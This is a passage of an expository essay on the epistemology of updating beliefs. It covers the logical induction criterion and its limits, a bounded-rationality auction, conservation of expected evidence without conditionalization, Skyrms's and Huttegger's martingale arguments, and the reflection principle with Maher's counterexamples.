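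The criterion also doesn't say how soon the reasoner must behave well. *Logical Induction* describes the convergence bounds as poor and the algorithm as "ultimately impractical". Even if the algorithm considered only ten sentences, with prices in whole cents, it would have more than 10²⁰ lists of prices to try. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of open research problems, adds that the theory provides no upper bounds on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and no usable estimate of how much computing a given task will take. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, still states the criterion in its original form, which limits the trader's computing time and risk but sets no date by which the reasoner must have learned anything.

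One reply is that the criterion applies to methods rather than single opinions. If a weather forecaster gives rain a 10 percent chance and it rains, that one forecast doesn't show whether her method is bad. This reply seems right, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. A method that produced good forecasts every day except one, when it produced nonsense, would plainly be worse than the same method without the lapse, and the criterion does not distinguish between them.

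The algorithm is stricter than the criterion here. It would reject the ruined list for day 23 if the combined trader could gain more than 2⁻²³ dollars from it, about a hundred-thousandth of a cent. It also keeps the combined trader's total profit below a dollar at every finite date, so it offers a guarantee that holds before the limit. But the combined trader is made up of a growing number of traders, and any one of them may have only a tiny share in it. That trader could then make a very large profit acting alone, even though the combined profit stays below a dollar. Which traders have the larger shares depends on the order in which the algorithm happens to list them.

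Another reply is that a logical inductor may become certain of a false sentence, but the criterion requires it to correct the mistake eventually. By contrast, a conditionalizer who gives credence zero to a true sentence can never raise it, whatever she learns. If mistakes are unavoidable for anyone with limited time to think, it is reasonable to prefer a standard that allows for them. The criterion still sets no limit on how long the correction may take.

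### What the criterion rules out

The criterion requires more than reaching the right answer eventually. A reasoner that gives every sentence a price of zero until the sentence is proved, and a price of one afterwards, is eventually right about every theorem, but it is not a logical inductor.

To see why, take the sentences "4 is the sum of two primes", "6 is the sum of two primes" and so on through the even numbers, and suppose that they are all true. Each is then a theorem, because a calculation can confirm it. A trader can buy a ticket on a sentence the lazy reasoner has not seen proved, collect a dollar when the proof arrives, and repeat this with later sentences for unlimited profit. The same trader can exploit any reasoner that keeps offering such tickets below, say, 99 cents on the day they come up. So in a logical inductor, the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* must tend to one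 dollar.

This holds however long the proofs take. Even if the proof of the *n*th sentence arrives only on day 2ⁿ, the reasoner must eventually become confident of each new sentence well before its proof appears, and by a growing margin. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. A reasoner using Eisenstat's prior could learn nothing about the next even number from a thousand earlier ones. A logical inductor must eventually learn such a pattern, although the criterion does not specify whether that will take a thousand cases or a trillion.

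The general claim that *every* even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, however, must have a price that tends to a limit below one unless the axioms prove it, for the same reason that the price of an undecidable sentence can't tend to one. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a good reasoner who has seen every instance of a general claim should become certain of the claim. No computable method can satisfy this condition and also be coherent in the limit, so logical inductors can't satisfy it.

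The criterion also has a good deal of indirect support. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner with logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of these: a program can compute its credences, and no practical Dutch book works against them. Ten others followed, including coherence in the limit and trust in one's own later beliefs. A condition with so many welcome consequences probably has something to do with good reasoning. But some of the ten hold only in the limit, or with errors that shrink slowly, so they don't answer the objection about single days.

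### Auctions and arguments

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, argue that any general theory of this kind must be limited to the long run. They think no theory could determine the right odds for a bet with a colleague on an open conjecture, or the best way to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. A rational reasoner will learn to bet at even odds on remote binary digits of pi, if nobody can predict them efficiently, but it need not start out doing so. If they are right, any such theory would share logical induction's inability to settle the right odds for the first bet.

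Their own theory is about choices. An agent faces one decision after another, and each time it picks an option, estimates the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees the reward for the option it picked. Efficient programs, which they call hypotheses, offer it advice by recommending an option and promising a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
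- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent may go on rejecting it only if it has tested the advice and the total shortfall of the rewards below the promises grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a sure payment of *x*, which varies from round to round, and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of pi is 1 and nothing otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly *x*. It always delivers what it promises, so from some round onwards the agent's estimate must be at least *x*. Other hypotheses recommend the bet and promise slightly less than 1/2. On average they deliver more than they promise, so the agent's estimate must also be at least 1/2 in the limit. The first condition then requires the agent to earn what it estimates. If it cannot predict the digits, it can do this only if,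 in all but a vanishing share of rounds, it takes the bet when *x* is below 1/2 and the sure payment when *x* is above 1/2.

An auction is enough to build such an agent. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but it can't bid more than it owns. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and keeps the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. The auctioneer pays each hypothesis a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited amount, so a hypothesis that has failed always gets another chance. The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses may use, and it doesn't search through lists of prices. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no agent of this kind can run within the time limit of its own hypotheses.

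The auction avoids much of the computation that the market requires, but the main objection still applies. An agent can make any finite number of terrible choices and still meet the theory's standard, because those choices change neither a long-run average nor whether a shortfall grows without limit. The auction also produces estimates of reward instead of credences in sentences, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could guarantee the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

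The auction and the market both give more influence to methods with good track records. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts this with a deductive approach, in which an estimator works out the value of a mathematical quantity from the arguments it has so far, even when they fall short of a proof. The paper's main proposed requirement is that the estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Such a rule seems to apply to a single estimate and the arguments behind it, so in principle it could be used to fault a bad estimate on a single day.

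## Conservation of expected evidence without conditioning

Conservation of expected evidence requires that a person's credence in a proposition equal the credence she expects to have in it later. She holds both opinions at the same time, so her beliefs on a single day can violate this condition, whereas they cannot violate the more recent logical induction criterion. Bayesians usually derive conservation of expected evidence from conditionalization, but it has a more general form that does not depend on conditionalization.

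### The average of the possible posteriors

In the first table of weather and results, the bettor's credence in a Stewball win was 0.3 and her credence in a wet track was 0.4. If she conditionalizes in the morning, she will move to 0.5 on a wet track and to 1/6 on a dry one. The average of these two numbers, weighted by how likely she thinks each kind of weather is, is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.3,

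which is the credence she already has. This always happens. Stewball must win on a wet track or on a dry one, so P(H) is the sum of P(H and E) and P(H and not-E), and the ratio formula turns this into

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E).

If someone conditionalizes, her credence in H after learning whether E is true will be either P(H | E) or P(H | not-E). Her present credence in H is therefore the average of these possible posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of E and not-E. A partition with more cells adds more terms to the average.

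So she cannot expect the evidence to change her credence in a particular direction. A wet track would raise it by 0.2 and a dry one would lower it by only 0.133, but a dry track is one and a half times as likely, so the expected change is zero. Similarly, a scientist who is almost sure that an experiment will support her theory a little must accept that the opposite result would be strong evidence against it. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince him of Miss Scarlet's guilt must already believe that she is guilty.

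This derivation needs a list of possible evidence and a plan to conditionalize on it. A radical probabilist may have neither.

### The version without evidence

The general version leaves the evidence out:

P_now(X) = E_now[P_later(X)].

E_now is the expected value calculated with the person's present credences. She takes each credence in X that she might have later, multiplies it by her present credence that she will have it, and adds up the results. Suppose she is wondering whether a friend will accept a job abroad, and she expects to think about it overnight. If she thinks she is equally likely to wake up with a credence of 0.9 or 0.5, her credence tonight should be 0.7. She doesn't have to say what would lead her to either number. If she has a list of the evidence she might receive and plans to conditionalize on it, her possible later credences are the posteriors, and the formula reduces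 to the familiar one.

The condition is also called the martingale property. In probability theory, a martingale is a sequence of quantities in which each is the expected value of the next, like a gambler's wealth in a series of fair games.

### A bet on one's own later opinion

Suppose a woman's credence in X is 0.70, but she expects it to be 0.60 next week. A bookmaker makes two trades with her now and one later:

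1. He pays her 60 cents for a ticket that pays him, in dollars, whatever her credence in X is next week.
2. He sells her a ticket for 70 cents that pays a dollar if X is true.
3. Next week he buys the ticket on X back at her new price.

She loses ten cents whatever she comes to think:

| Her credence next week | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on her later credence | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
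| Ticket on X, bought and sold back | −0.50 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Her total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

If her later credence is *q*, she pays out *q* on one ticket and receives *q* for the other. These payments cancel, so she loses 10 cents, the difference between the 70 cents she paid and the 60 cents she received earlier. If she expected her credence to rise to 0.80, the bookmaker would reverse all three trades.

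Lewis's bookmaker had to know which credence the bettor would move to if the track was wet, but this one needs only the two prices the woman will quote him tonight. Neither of them has to know what she might learn during the week or how she will respond to it. Having no plan could protect her from Lewis's bets, but it doesn't protect her from these as long as she has some expectation about where her credence will end up.

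Even if she refuses to put a price on her later credence, she is not entirely safe. If she is sure that her credence will be below 0.65, the bookmaker can sell her the ticket on X for 70 cents and be sure of buying it back for less than 65. In 1995, Bas van Fraassen proposed a condition that covers such cases. It requires only that a person's present opinion lie within the range of the opinions she might come to have.

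Christensen's comparison with a married couple is a problem for this argument too. A husband with a credence of 0.70 in rain may expect his wife's credence to be 0.60. The couple loses ten cents if he makes the first two trades, using her credence in place of his own later one, and she then sells the ticket on rain at her price. But he can reasonably expect her to disagree with him. The bets show that a single person is irrational only if she ought to defer to her later opinion, and she has good reason not to if she expects to be drunk by then.

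Huttegger's *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) derives a martingale principle without a bookmaker, for cases with finitely many possibilities. It starts from the idea that genuine learning does not foreseeably lead to harmful decisions. For example, suppose the woman is certain that her credence in X will fall from 0.70 to 0.60 by next week, and somebody offers her a ticket on X for 65 cents, which she can buy now or next week. By her present credence the ticket is worth five cents more than its price, but she knows that she will turn it down next week. She would therefore pay to decide now rather than next week. That makes sense if she expects the week to cloud her judgment, but it would be strange if she thought of the week as a chance to learn.

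### From Goldstein to Skyrms

The statistician Michael Goldstein argued for the general version in *The Prevision of a Prevision* (1983), whose title uses de Finetti's word for an expectation. In a passage that Huttegger quotes in *Reflection* (2017), Goldstein admits that he may be unable to describe "the precise reasons how or why these changes will occur" in his beliefs, but he thinks coherence still guides what he should now believe about the changes. A year later van Fraassen defended a stronger condition, reflection, which requires a person's credence in X to be *y*, given that her later credence in X will be *y*. Averaging over the possible values of *y* gives conservation of expected evidence. *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger 2013) explains that van Fraassen's bets have the same form as Lewis's, while Goldstein's argument is more general and also covers estimates of other quantities.

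Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, derives the principle without any model of learning. He begins with a fruit market where an apple costs one dollar today and an orange costs three. Tomorrow, an orange will cost one dollar and an apple either one or two. A trader sells an orange she doesn't have, promising to deliver it tomorrow, and spends two of the three dollars on apples. Tomorrow she can swap one apple for the orange she owes, so she comes out at least a dollar ahead.

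Her trick works because apples cost less than oranges today but will cost at least as much on both of tomorrow's possible price lists. In general, by the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, a trader can make a riskless profit of this kind unless today's price list is a sum of tomorrow's possible lists, each multiplied by a nonnegative number.

Skyrms then replaces the fruit with tickets on propositions, so that the prices are credences. If we ignore interest, a ticket that is certain to pay a dollar costs a dollar on both days, so the multipliers must add up to one. Today's credences must therefore be a weighted average of tomorrow's possible credences. The weights are not yet connected with what the person expects, so Skyrms adds tickets on tomorrow's credences to connect them.

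Suppose that tomorrow's credence in X will be either 0.9 or 0.5, and that the two seem equally likely today. Consider a ticket that pays a dollar if tomorrow's credence is 0.9, and a stricter ticket that pays a dollar only if X is also true. If tomorrow's credence is 0.5, both tickets will be worthless. If it is 0.9, the first will be worth a dollar and the stricter one 90 cents. In both cases the stricter ticket will be worth nine-tenths as much as the first, so it must cost nine-tenths as much today. The first costs 50 cents, so the stricter one must cost 45 cents. By the same reasoning, a ticket that pays a dollar if tomorrow's credence is 0.5 and X is true must cost 25 cents. Together, the 45-cent and 25-cent tickets pay a dollar if X is true and nothing otherwise, so today's credence in X must be 0.70, the expected value of tomorrow's.

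For this argument, Skyrms assumes that everyone eventually finds out whether X is true, "perhaps on Judgment Day". He points out that tickets on tomorrow's credences are less troublesome than tickets on X itself, because we find out tomorrow who wins them, even if nobody ever learns whether X is true.

Skyrms's result also limits Jeffrey's rule, which by itself permits almost any change in credence. Suppose the draper's credence that the cloth is green is 0.30, and he expects that a look by candlelight will leave it at either 0.70 or 0.50. He can follow Jeffrey's rule in both cases by keeping his credences conditional on each colour unchanged. But because he expects to end up at 0.50 or more, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from him before he looks.

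Conditionalization survives in one sense. Skyrms observes that once a person has credences about her later credences, coherence requires her to conditionalize on propositions about what those later credences are. This will not help her decide what to think, because she can learn such a proposition only after reaching her new credence.

### When later credence can take any value

Skyrms's tickets work if there are finitely many possible later credences. If a person's later credence could be any number from 0 to 1, she may give each number a probability of zero, and the ratio formula then leaves her credences conditional on that number undefined. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* treats the principle in measure theory, which can handle such cases, and defends it by appeal to coherence over time and the value of information.

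Huttegger's 2013 paper sets out what such a treatment needs. It represents the person's later credence in X as a random variable Y, a function that gives the credence she would have in each possible world. This requires two things:

- Each possible world must determine her later credence in X.
- She must already have credences in propositions such as "my later credence in X will be below 0.6".

Measure theory then supplies P(X | Y), her present credence in X conditional on the value of Y, even where the ratio formula fails. Its expected value is always her present credence:

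E[P(X | Y)] = P(X).

This resembles conservation of expected evidence, but it holds for every coherent person, including one who expects to be brainwashed. It concerns her current credence in X given that her later credence, Y, takes a certain value, and she may think that Y will be badly wrong. To constrain the later credences themselves, we must add that Y equals P(X | Y) with probability one. This condition is reflection again, and Huttegger, who reserves the name "martingale property" for it, says that it does not follow from the mathematics alone. He argues for it on the grounds that, among all the ways of setting a credence in X using only the information in Y, P(X | Y) has the lowest expected inaccuracy on the Brier score and a wide class of similar measures.

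A person can meet the two requirements without a list of possible evidence. The physicist who cannot yet state her colleague's theory can still have opinions about how confident she will be tomorrow that an experiment will succeed. Huttegger allows for cases where nothing happens except that the person thinks about a topic.

However, the theory assumes her credences are coherent, so it cannot describe someone working out a digit of pi. If a program determined a coherent person's later credences, she would know its output in advance.

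### "No Expected Net Update"

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version for reasoners who are not coherent yet. Take a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, which a program can generate efficiently, and a function *f* that picks a later day *m* = *f*(*n*) for each day *n*. Their theorem, "No Expected Net Update", states that for every logical inductor

P_n(φ_n) − E_n[P_m(φ_n)] → 0 as *n* → ∞.

So the gap between a sentence's current price and the price the reasoner expects it to have on the chosen later day approaches zero over time.

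The later day may be tomorrow, day 2*n*, or even day 2ⁿ. The function *f* must map each day *n* to a later day *f*(*n*), and a program must be able to compute *f*(*n*) in time polynomial in *f*(*n*). A trader who opens a trade on day *n* can then recognize the day on which to close it.

On day *n* the reasoner has not had time to work out its later prices, but it can price sentences about them. To form its expectation of a later price, it averages its prices for the *n* sentences "the later price is above 0", "the later price is above 1/*n*" and so on up to (*n* − 1)/*n*. If it were certain on day 10 that the later price would be 0.65, seven of the ten sentences would have a price of one and the other three a price of zero, so its expectation would be 0.70. The rounding error is never more than 1/*n*, so it goes to zero as *n* grows.

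The proof starts from the later day, when the reasoner has nearly accurate beliefs about its own current prices. Its price for the sentence and its expectation of that price therefore almost agree. A theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call preemptive learning then implies that the reasoner's price for the sentence on day *n* almost agrees with its expectation, on day *n*, of the later price.

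A trader could exploit a lasting gap with the same trades that cost the woman ten cents. Suppose that on day *n* a ticket on the sentence costs 70 cents, and a second ticket, which pays whatever the first is priced at on day *f*(*n*), costs 60. The trader sells the first ticket, buys the second, and closes both positions on day *f*(*n*), when they are worth almost the same, keeping about ten cents. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could wait for each pair of trades to close before opening the next, and its profits would grow without limit.

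Like the criterion, the theorem doesn't limit how long the reasoner may take to comply, so it is weaker than what Goldstein and Skyrms require. But it covers changes of mind that come from thinking alone. If the reasoner knows from a pattern in its later prices that they will be 0.9 for every sentence on the list, it must learn to price those sentences at about 0.9 today.

### Obeying Bayes on average

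Errors in later credences can cancel out in the average. Suppose the woman again expects her later credence in X to be 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability, but thinks X is 70 percent likely in either case. Her current credence in X is 0.7, as conservation of expected evidence requires, even though she believes that she will learn nothing about X from her later credence.

Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out in the long run with a version of their theorem that holds under conditions. It applies to any efficiently generated list of quantities X_n between 0 and 1, and to weights *w* between 0 and 1 that a program can efficiently calculate from the reasoner's prices up to day *m*, where *m* is again *f*(*n*):

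E_n[X_n × *w*] − E_n[E_m(X_n) × *w*] → 0 as *n* → ∞.

In the example, X_n is the value of a bundle of goods. The weight is 1 if the reasoner will value the bundle at clearly more than 70 cents on the later day, 0 if it will value it at less, and something in between near the boundary. If the expected weight is not close to zero, we can divide by it, and the theorem then implies that the reasoner's present estimate of the value, given that it will later put the bundle above 70 cents, matches the later estimate it expects in those cases. The woman fails this test because her later credence in X will be 0.9 if it is above 0.7, but her present credence in X on that condition is only 0.7.

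Demski's advice to radical probabilists has a similar form. He tells them to obey Bayes' law in expectation, which means that if a person is bound to find out by some later time whether E is true, then

E_now[P_later(H) | E] = P_now(H | E).

The bettor who had no plan obeys this rule, because the credences she expected to have in a win on a wet track averaged 0.8, equal to her conditional credence. Demski states the rule without proof and warns that it may depend on how one formalizes radical probabilism and may need further conditions, such as P(E) > 0.

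For coherent credences, one can prove the rule by combining Lewis's bets with the ticket on later credence. Suppose the bettor's credence in H given E is 0.80, but she expects her later credence in H to be 0.70 if E turns out to be true. The bookmaker makes his usual three trades at these prices and agrees to refund every ticket if E is false. He gains ten cents if E is true and nothing otherwise, and he can spread the gain over both cases with a side bet on E. The proof needs both of Demski's conditions. The bettor must know whether E is true when the bookmaker buys back the ticket on H, and her credence in E must be above zero for the side bet to work.

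The conditional theorem gives logical inductors an approximate version of the rule. If a program can efficiently determine by day *m* whether E is true, the weight can be 1 when E is true and 0 when it is false. Dividing by the price of E then gives Demski's equation in the limit, if this price stays above some fixed positive number. But the theorem supports the rule only when the reasoner can check E by day *m*, because otherwise the weight can't be set according to whether E is true.

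### Drift that an observer sees

Conservation of expected evidence constrains what a person expects her credence to do. It doesn't say that her credence will have no trend.

Suppose a bag contains either three red balls for every white one or three white for every red, and a woman thinks the two are equally likely. She draws a ball. Her credence that the bag is mostly red will go to 0.75 if the ball is red and to 0.25 if it is white. She thinks either colour equally likely, so her expected credence is 0.50, the same as now. But the experimenter who filled the bag knows that it is mostly red. He expects her credence to rise to

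3/4 × 0.75 + 1/4 × 0.25 = 0.625.

If she keeps drawing balls and putting them back, he will almost certainly see her credence climb towards one, even though she conditionalizes correctly at every step. Someone learning about a true proposition will tend to become more confident of it, and an observer who already knows it is true can predict this when the learner can't.

A single change of mind is even weaker evidence of a violation, since by Diaconis and Zabell's theorem almost any one change could have come from conditionalizing on something. Huttegger extended this result in 2024 from one change to a set of possible changes. A person could reach each of her possible later credences by conditionalizing on a different cell of some partition exactly when her present credences are a weighted average of them, with the same weights for every state. The draper's move from 0.30 to 0.70 for green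 does not by itself show a violation. But if he could only have ended at 0.70 or 0.50, no weighted average would give 0.30, so he could not have been conditionalizing, even in a richer language. Huttegger takes such a failure as a sign, at least to a first approximation, that the change did not come from learning.

An observer therefore needs more than a record of credences to establish a violation. The most direct method is to ask the person, at one time, for her current credence in X and the credence she expects to have later. If she answers 0.70 and 0.60, she has violated the norm, whatever her later credence turns out to be.

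He could also try to find every credence she might have ended up with. This is seldom possible with people, but researchers can restart a language model from the same point many times, and some tests for drift do this. But the list must be complete. If a reasoner starts at 0.70 and ends slightly higher in all twenty trials, the trials may have missed a rare result that would have lowered its credence a lot.

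A third method is to look at many separate questions whose answers vary as much as the person thinks they do. If the experimenter tosses a coin to decide how to fill each of a thousand bags, and tells the woman so, the average change in her credence after one draw from each bag should be close to zero. If her credence rises by 0.05 on average, something is probably wrong with the way she updates. She may still not expect this drift, perhaps because the light is poor and she doesn't realize that she sometimes mistakes a white ball for a red one. She violates the norm only if she comes to expect the drift and doesn't adjust her present credence.

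Someone can therefore satisfy the norm without ever learning from her record. Suppose every bag turns out to be mostly red, but she is certain that a fair coin decides each one. For each new bag, her credence that it is mostly red will start at 0.50 and rise by 0.125 on average after one draw, and she will never expect this rise. A logical inductor cannot go on like this. If its prices for an efficiently generated list of sentences always rose by at least five cents between day *n* and day *f*(*n*), a trader could buy on the first day, sell on the second and repeat this forever. A drift violates the logical induction criterion if it never ends and an efficient trader can profit from it, though no finite record of prices could prove that it will never end.

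## Trust in one's own later beliefs

A person can obey conservation of expected evidence and still have no confidence in what she will come to believe. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, describes a harmless drug that makes people certain of how a coin will land. A woman who might take it thinks it is equally likely to make her certain of heads or of tails. Her credence in heads is 0.5 now and would be 1 or 0 afterwards, so her expected later credence is 0.5, as conservation requires. Yet she may reasonably think that the drug will give her no information about the coin.

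She violates reflection, the condition that, given that one's later credence in X will be *y*, one's present credence in X is *y*:

P_now(X | P_later(X) = *y*) = *y*.

Reflection requires her current credence in heads, given that she will be certain of heads, to be 1, but it is 0.5.

### How reflection is related to the other norms

Reflection implies conservation of expected evidence. A person's present credence in X is the average of her credences in X given each value *y* that her later credence might take, weighted by how likely she thinks each value is. Reflection makes each of those conditional credences equal to *y*, so her present credence equals her expected later credence. The drug example shows that conservation does not imply reflection.

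Goldstein and van Fraassen defended a version of reflection that covers all of a person's credences at once. Her present credence in any proposition, given that she will later have the whole set of credences *q*, must equal the credence *q* gives it. On Maher's account of learning, this version also includes conditionalization as the case in which a single proposition sums up what she learns. He says that a person thinks she would learn E and nothing else from a change if supposing she will end up with the new credences has the same effect on her present opinions as supposing E. If she also satisfies reflection, her new credences must equal her old ones given E, as conditionalization requires.

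Reflection is therefore a natural candidate for the general norm that radical probabilists need. But it has consequences that are hard to accept.

### The drinker and the forgotten lunch

Maher's best-known counterexample is a woman who is sure that she can't drive safely after ten drinks, and also sure that after ten drinks she would be certain that she could. Reflection requires her to be confident now that this later certainty would be correct. So if she knows that she will have ten drinks tonight, she must be certain, while still sober, that she will be able to drive home safely.

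One might reply that a rational person wouldn't drink so much, but somebody could force her to. Another reply is that the drunk woman would not be the same person, so the sober woman gives no credence to having those beliefs herself. Maher calls this a desperate move, because nobody is certain that ten drinks would make them a different person.

Van Fraassen defended reflection with bets like Lewis's. Suppose that the woman thinks she is as likely as not to get drunk tonight, and that a bookmaker offers her one bet now and another if she does:

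| | She stays sober | Drunk, and can drive safely | Drunk, and can't drive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet, offered now | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Second bet, offered once she is drunk | no bet | +1 | −3 |
| Her total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first bet is worth half a dollar by her sober credences, because she assigns zero credence to the middle column. Once drunk, she will be certain that the second bet wins. If she takes both, she loses a dollar whatever happens.

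Maher replies that she will turn down the first bet, because she knows that she would accept the second when drunk and so lose a dollar. He compares her to someone who thinks rain is as likely as not but refuses an even bet on it, because he would pay tax on his winnings and couldn't deduct his losses. If she is unsure whether the bookmaker will come back with the second bet, she might reasonably take the first, but then she is not certain to lose.

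He thinks that Lewis's argument for conditionalization fails for the same reason. Someone who accepts Ramsey's reading of Dutch books could answer that the two bets matter because they reveal a conflict between the bettor's valuations, not because she loses money. This answer has some force against Lewis's bettor, who had no reason to distrust her own plan. It has little force against the drinker, whose sober and drunken valuations ought to conflict because ten drinks produced one of them.

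Van Fraassen also argued from integrity. He said that stating a credence is a kind of commitment. People undermine their integrity if they say that they might not keep a promise of marriage even if they made one, and he thought that refusing to stand behind one's later credences was similar. Maher thinks the drinker is more like someone who says today that it would be foolish to promise to marry a certain man. She is declining to endorse a commitment that she might make later, rather than threatening to break it.

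Forgetting causes the same difficulty without drink or drugs. Suppose a woman had soup for lunch today and is practically certain of it. By next year she will have forgotten. She has soup about one day in ten, so her credence that she had it today will be about 0.1. Reflection, and even conservation, would require her to doubt now that she had soup. Her later credence will be sensible for someone who remembers so little, but she is right not to defer to it, because she now knows something her later self won't. The standard theory avoids such cases by assuming perfect memory, since a conditionalizer never loses a proposition she has learned. Logical induction makes a similar assumption, because each day's set of theorems includes all the earlier ones.

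### Changes that count as learning

An obvious response is to require reflection only when a person expects to learn something. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms treats reflection as the mark of a learning experience. His example of a failure of reflection is Ulysses, who believes the sirens' song will make him stop fearing the rocks. His present credence in the danger, conditional on his later credence being below 0.1, is well above 0.1. He therefore tries to avoid hearing the song, and arranges to be unable to act on it if he does.

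Maher agrees that to regard a change as learning is just to satisfy reflection with respect to it. He varies the coin example to show that the cause of the change doesn't matter. If a man called Persi can make the coin land as he likes and will truthfully say what he has chosen, a woman who asks him will learn how it will land. If Persi has no idea but is so persuasive that she would believe him anyway, she will become just as certain but learn nothing. She could even learn the result from the drug, if a genie were going to make the coin match whatever the drug led her to believe. Learning doesn't require new evidence either. A person who doesn't know the square root of 289 may expect to settle on a number after enough thought, and may regard that change as learning.

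Maher therefore charges that the restricted norm is empty. If defenders of reflection restrict it to changes with certain causes, such as testimony but not drugs, the variations on Persi and the genie provide new counterexamples. If they restrict it to changes that the person regards as learning, nobody can violate the norm, because a change that violated reflection would not count as learning. In 1988, Jeffrey proposed requiring reflection only for "reasonable" changes, but he did not say which those were. Maher thinks that Jeffrey faces the same choice.

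The charge is correct to the extent that the restricted norm can't show that Ulysses or the drinker has made a mistake. But the norm still rules out some combinations of opinions. If someone says that she expects to learn from a week of reading, and also that the week will on average leave her less confident of X than she is now, she has contradicted herself. She can lower her credence today or admit that she doesn't trust the reading.

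Maher argues that it is usually irrational to *choose* a change in belief that violates reflection, though violating reflection is not in itself irrational. Suppose that a bookmaker will pay the woman a dollar if she calls the coin correctly and charge her two if she doesn't. She now thinks heads and tails equally likely, so she would lose 50 cents on average and doesn't bet. If she took the drug, she would become certain of a result and bet on it. By her present credences that bet has an expected loss of 50 cents, so she should refuse the drug.

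Maher proves a general result of this kind. It concerns two acts that matter only through their effect on later choices and neither influence the facts at stake nor provide evidence about them. If every change of credence that might follow the second act satisfies reflection, and the person would learn nothing from the first act that they wouldn't learn from the second, then the second has at least as much expected utility as the first.

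The conditions are necessary. If a superior being gave eternal bliss to everyone who was certain that pigs can fly, it could be rational to take a pill that produced this certainty. A more ordinary exception arises if the woman visits Persi thinking that what he tells her has a 90 percent chance of being right, but knowing that she will leave certain of it. The change violates reflection, because her probability will rise to 1 when her present opinion supports only 0.9. She can still learn something from the visit, even though she doesn't entirely trust the change. Her expected gain from talking to him is 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, or 70 cents, and she has no other way to get the information.

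### A process worth trusting

Demski faces the same problem, because radical probabilism lets credences change in almost any way. He imagines a reasoner with a series of belief states P₁, P₂, P₃, ... who can either go on thinking, and reach the next state in the series, or take a psychedelic pill that will replace that state with some unrelated state Q. A radical probabilist who trusts her own thinking does not have to accept Q just because it would be her next belief state. She has a concept of what Demski calls a "virtuous epistemic process" and is willing to believe what that process will produce, but she does not trust the result of an interruption like the pill unless she has a reason to.

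This describes how sensible people treat their later opinions, but it doesn't follow from the axioms, as Demski acknowledged in the comments under his essay. A reader had asked where the idea came from, and whether someone's notion of virtue might be so loose that they trusted whatever they came to believe. Demski replied that he had been describing what he saw as the sensible interpretation of the axioms, and that the idea needed more work. A person who regards the pill as a source of insight can still be coherent, provided her other credences fit with this.

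Maher's charge applies here too. The norm is empty if a virtuous process is any process the reasoner trusts, so we have to describe the process independently of her trust in it. Demski points out that people can't describe their own reasoning this way. We think doing philosophy improves our opinions, but we have no exact specification of how we think, so we can't always tell a continuation of our thinking from a disruption. A logical inductor can do better, because its whole series of belief states has a mathematical definition.

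### Sentences about their own later price

Such a reasoner can't satisfy reflection exactly, even though it doesn't drink or forget and nobody interferes with it. One reason is that it never knows its own beliefs exactly, while the version of reflection that covers a whole set of credences *q* requires it to. Given that the reasoner will have *q*, its present credence that it will have *q* is 1. By reflection, *q* must also give that proposition credence 1, so the later self must be certain of what all its own credences are.

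Skyrms explicitly assumes this when he argues for reflection. Without it, even the version for single propositions has problems. Kevin Dorst, in *Evidence*, states reflection for bodies of evidence. If a person learns that a body of evidence at least as informed as her own gives 0.7 support to the claim that a plane is safe, she should be 0.7 confident that the plane is safe. Dorst remarks that this sounds like a truism, but a theorem that Dov Samet published in 1997 implies that reflection is inconsistent with uncertainty about what the evidence supports. Logical inductors always have some uncertainty of this kind. They learn to recognize, with errors that shrink towards zero, whether one of their current prices lies in a given range, but they may never be sure whether a price at the very edge of the range lies inside it.

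Certain sentences make the failure easy to see. One can use a method of Gödel's to write a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "On day *f*(*n*), the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents," where *f*(*n*) is again some day later than *n*. If the reasoner learned on day *n* that the later price would be 49 cents, it would know that the sentence was true, and its credence should be 1. If the later price would instead be exactly 50 cents, the sentence would be false, and on learning this the reasoner should have credence 0. The same reasoning applies at every other price, so reflection gives the wrong answer for every value of *y*.

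This doesn't make the later price a mistake. The price determines whether the sentence is true, so anyone who learns the price in advance has information that the later market can't use in setting it. Skyrms's 2006 betting argument for reflection avoids this problem because it starts with "first-order" propositions, like the result of a horse race, whose truth doesn't depend on tomorrow's credences.

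When the day came, there would be no credence that a reasoner who always knew her own credences could coherently give such a sentence. If her credence were below one half, she would be certain that the sentence was true, so her credence would have to be 1. If it were one half or more, she would be certain that the sentence was false, so it would have to be 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues consider, for each day *n*, the sentence "The price of this sentence on day *n* is below 80 cents." They show that a logical inductor's prices for these sentences tend to 80 cents as *n* grows. Traders would buy at any clearly lower price and sell at any clearly higher one, so the price ends up too close to 80 cents for any efficient trader to tell which side it is on. To such a trader, the sentence looks 80 percent likely to be true.

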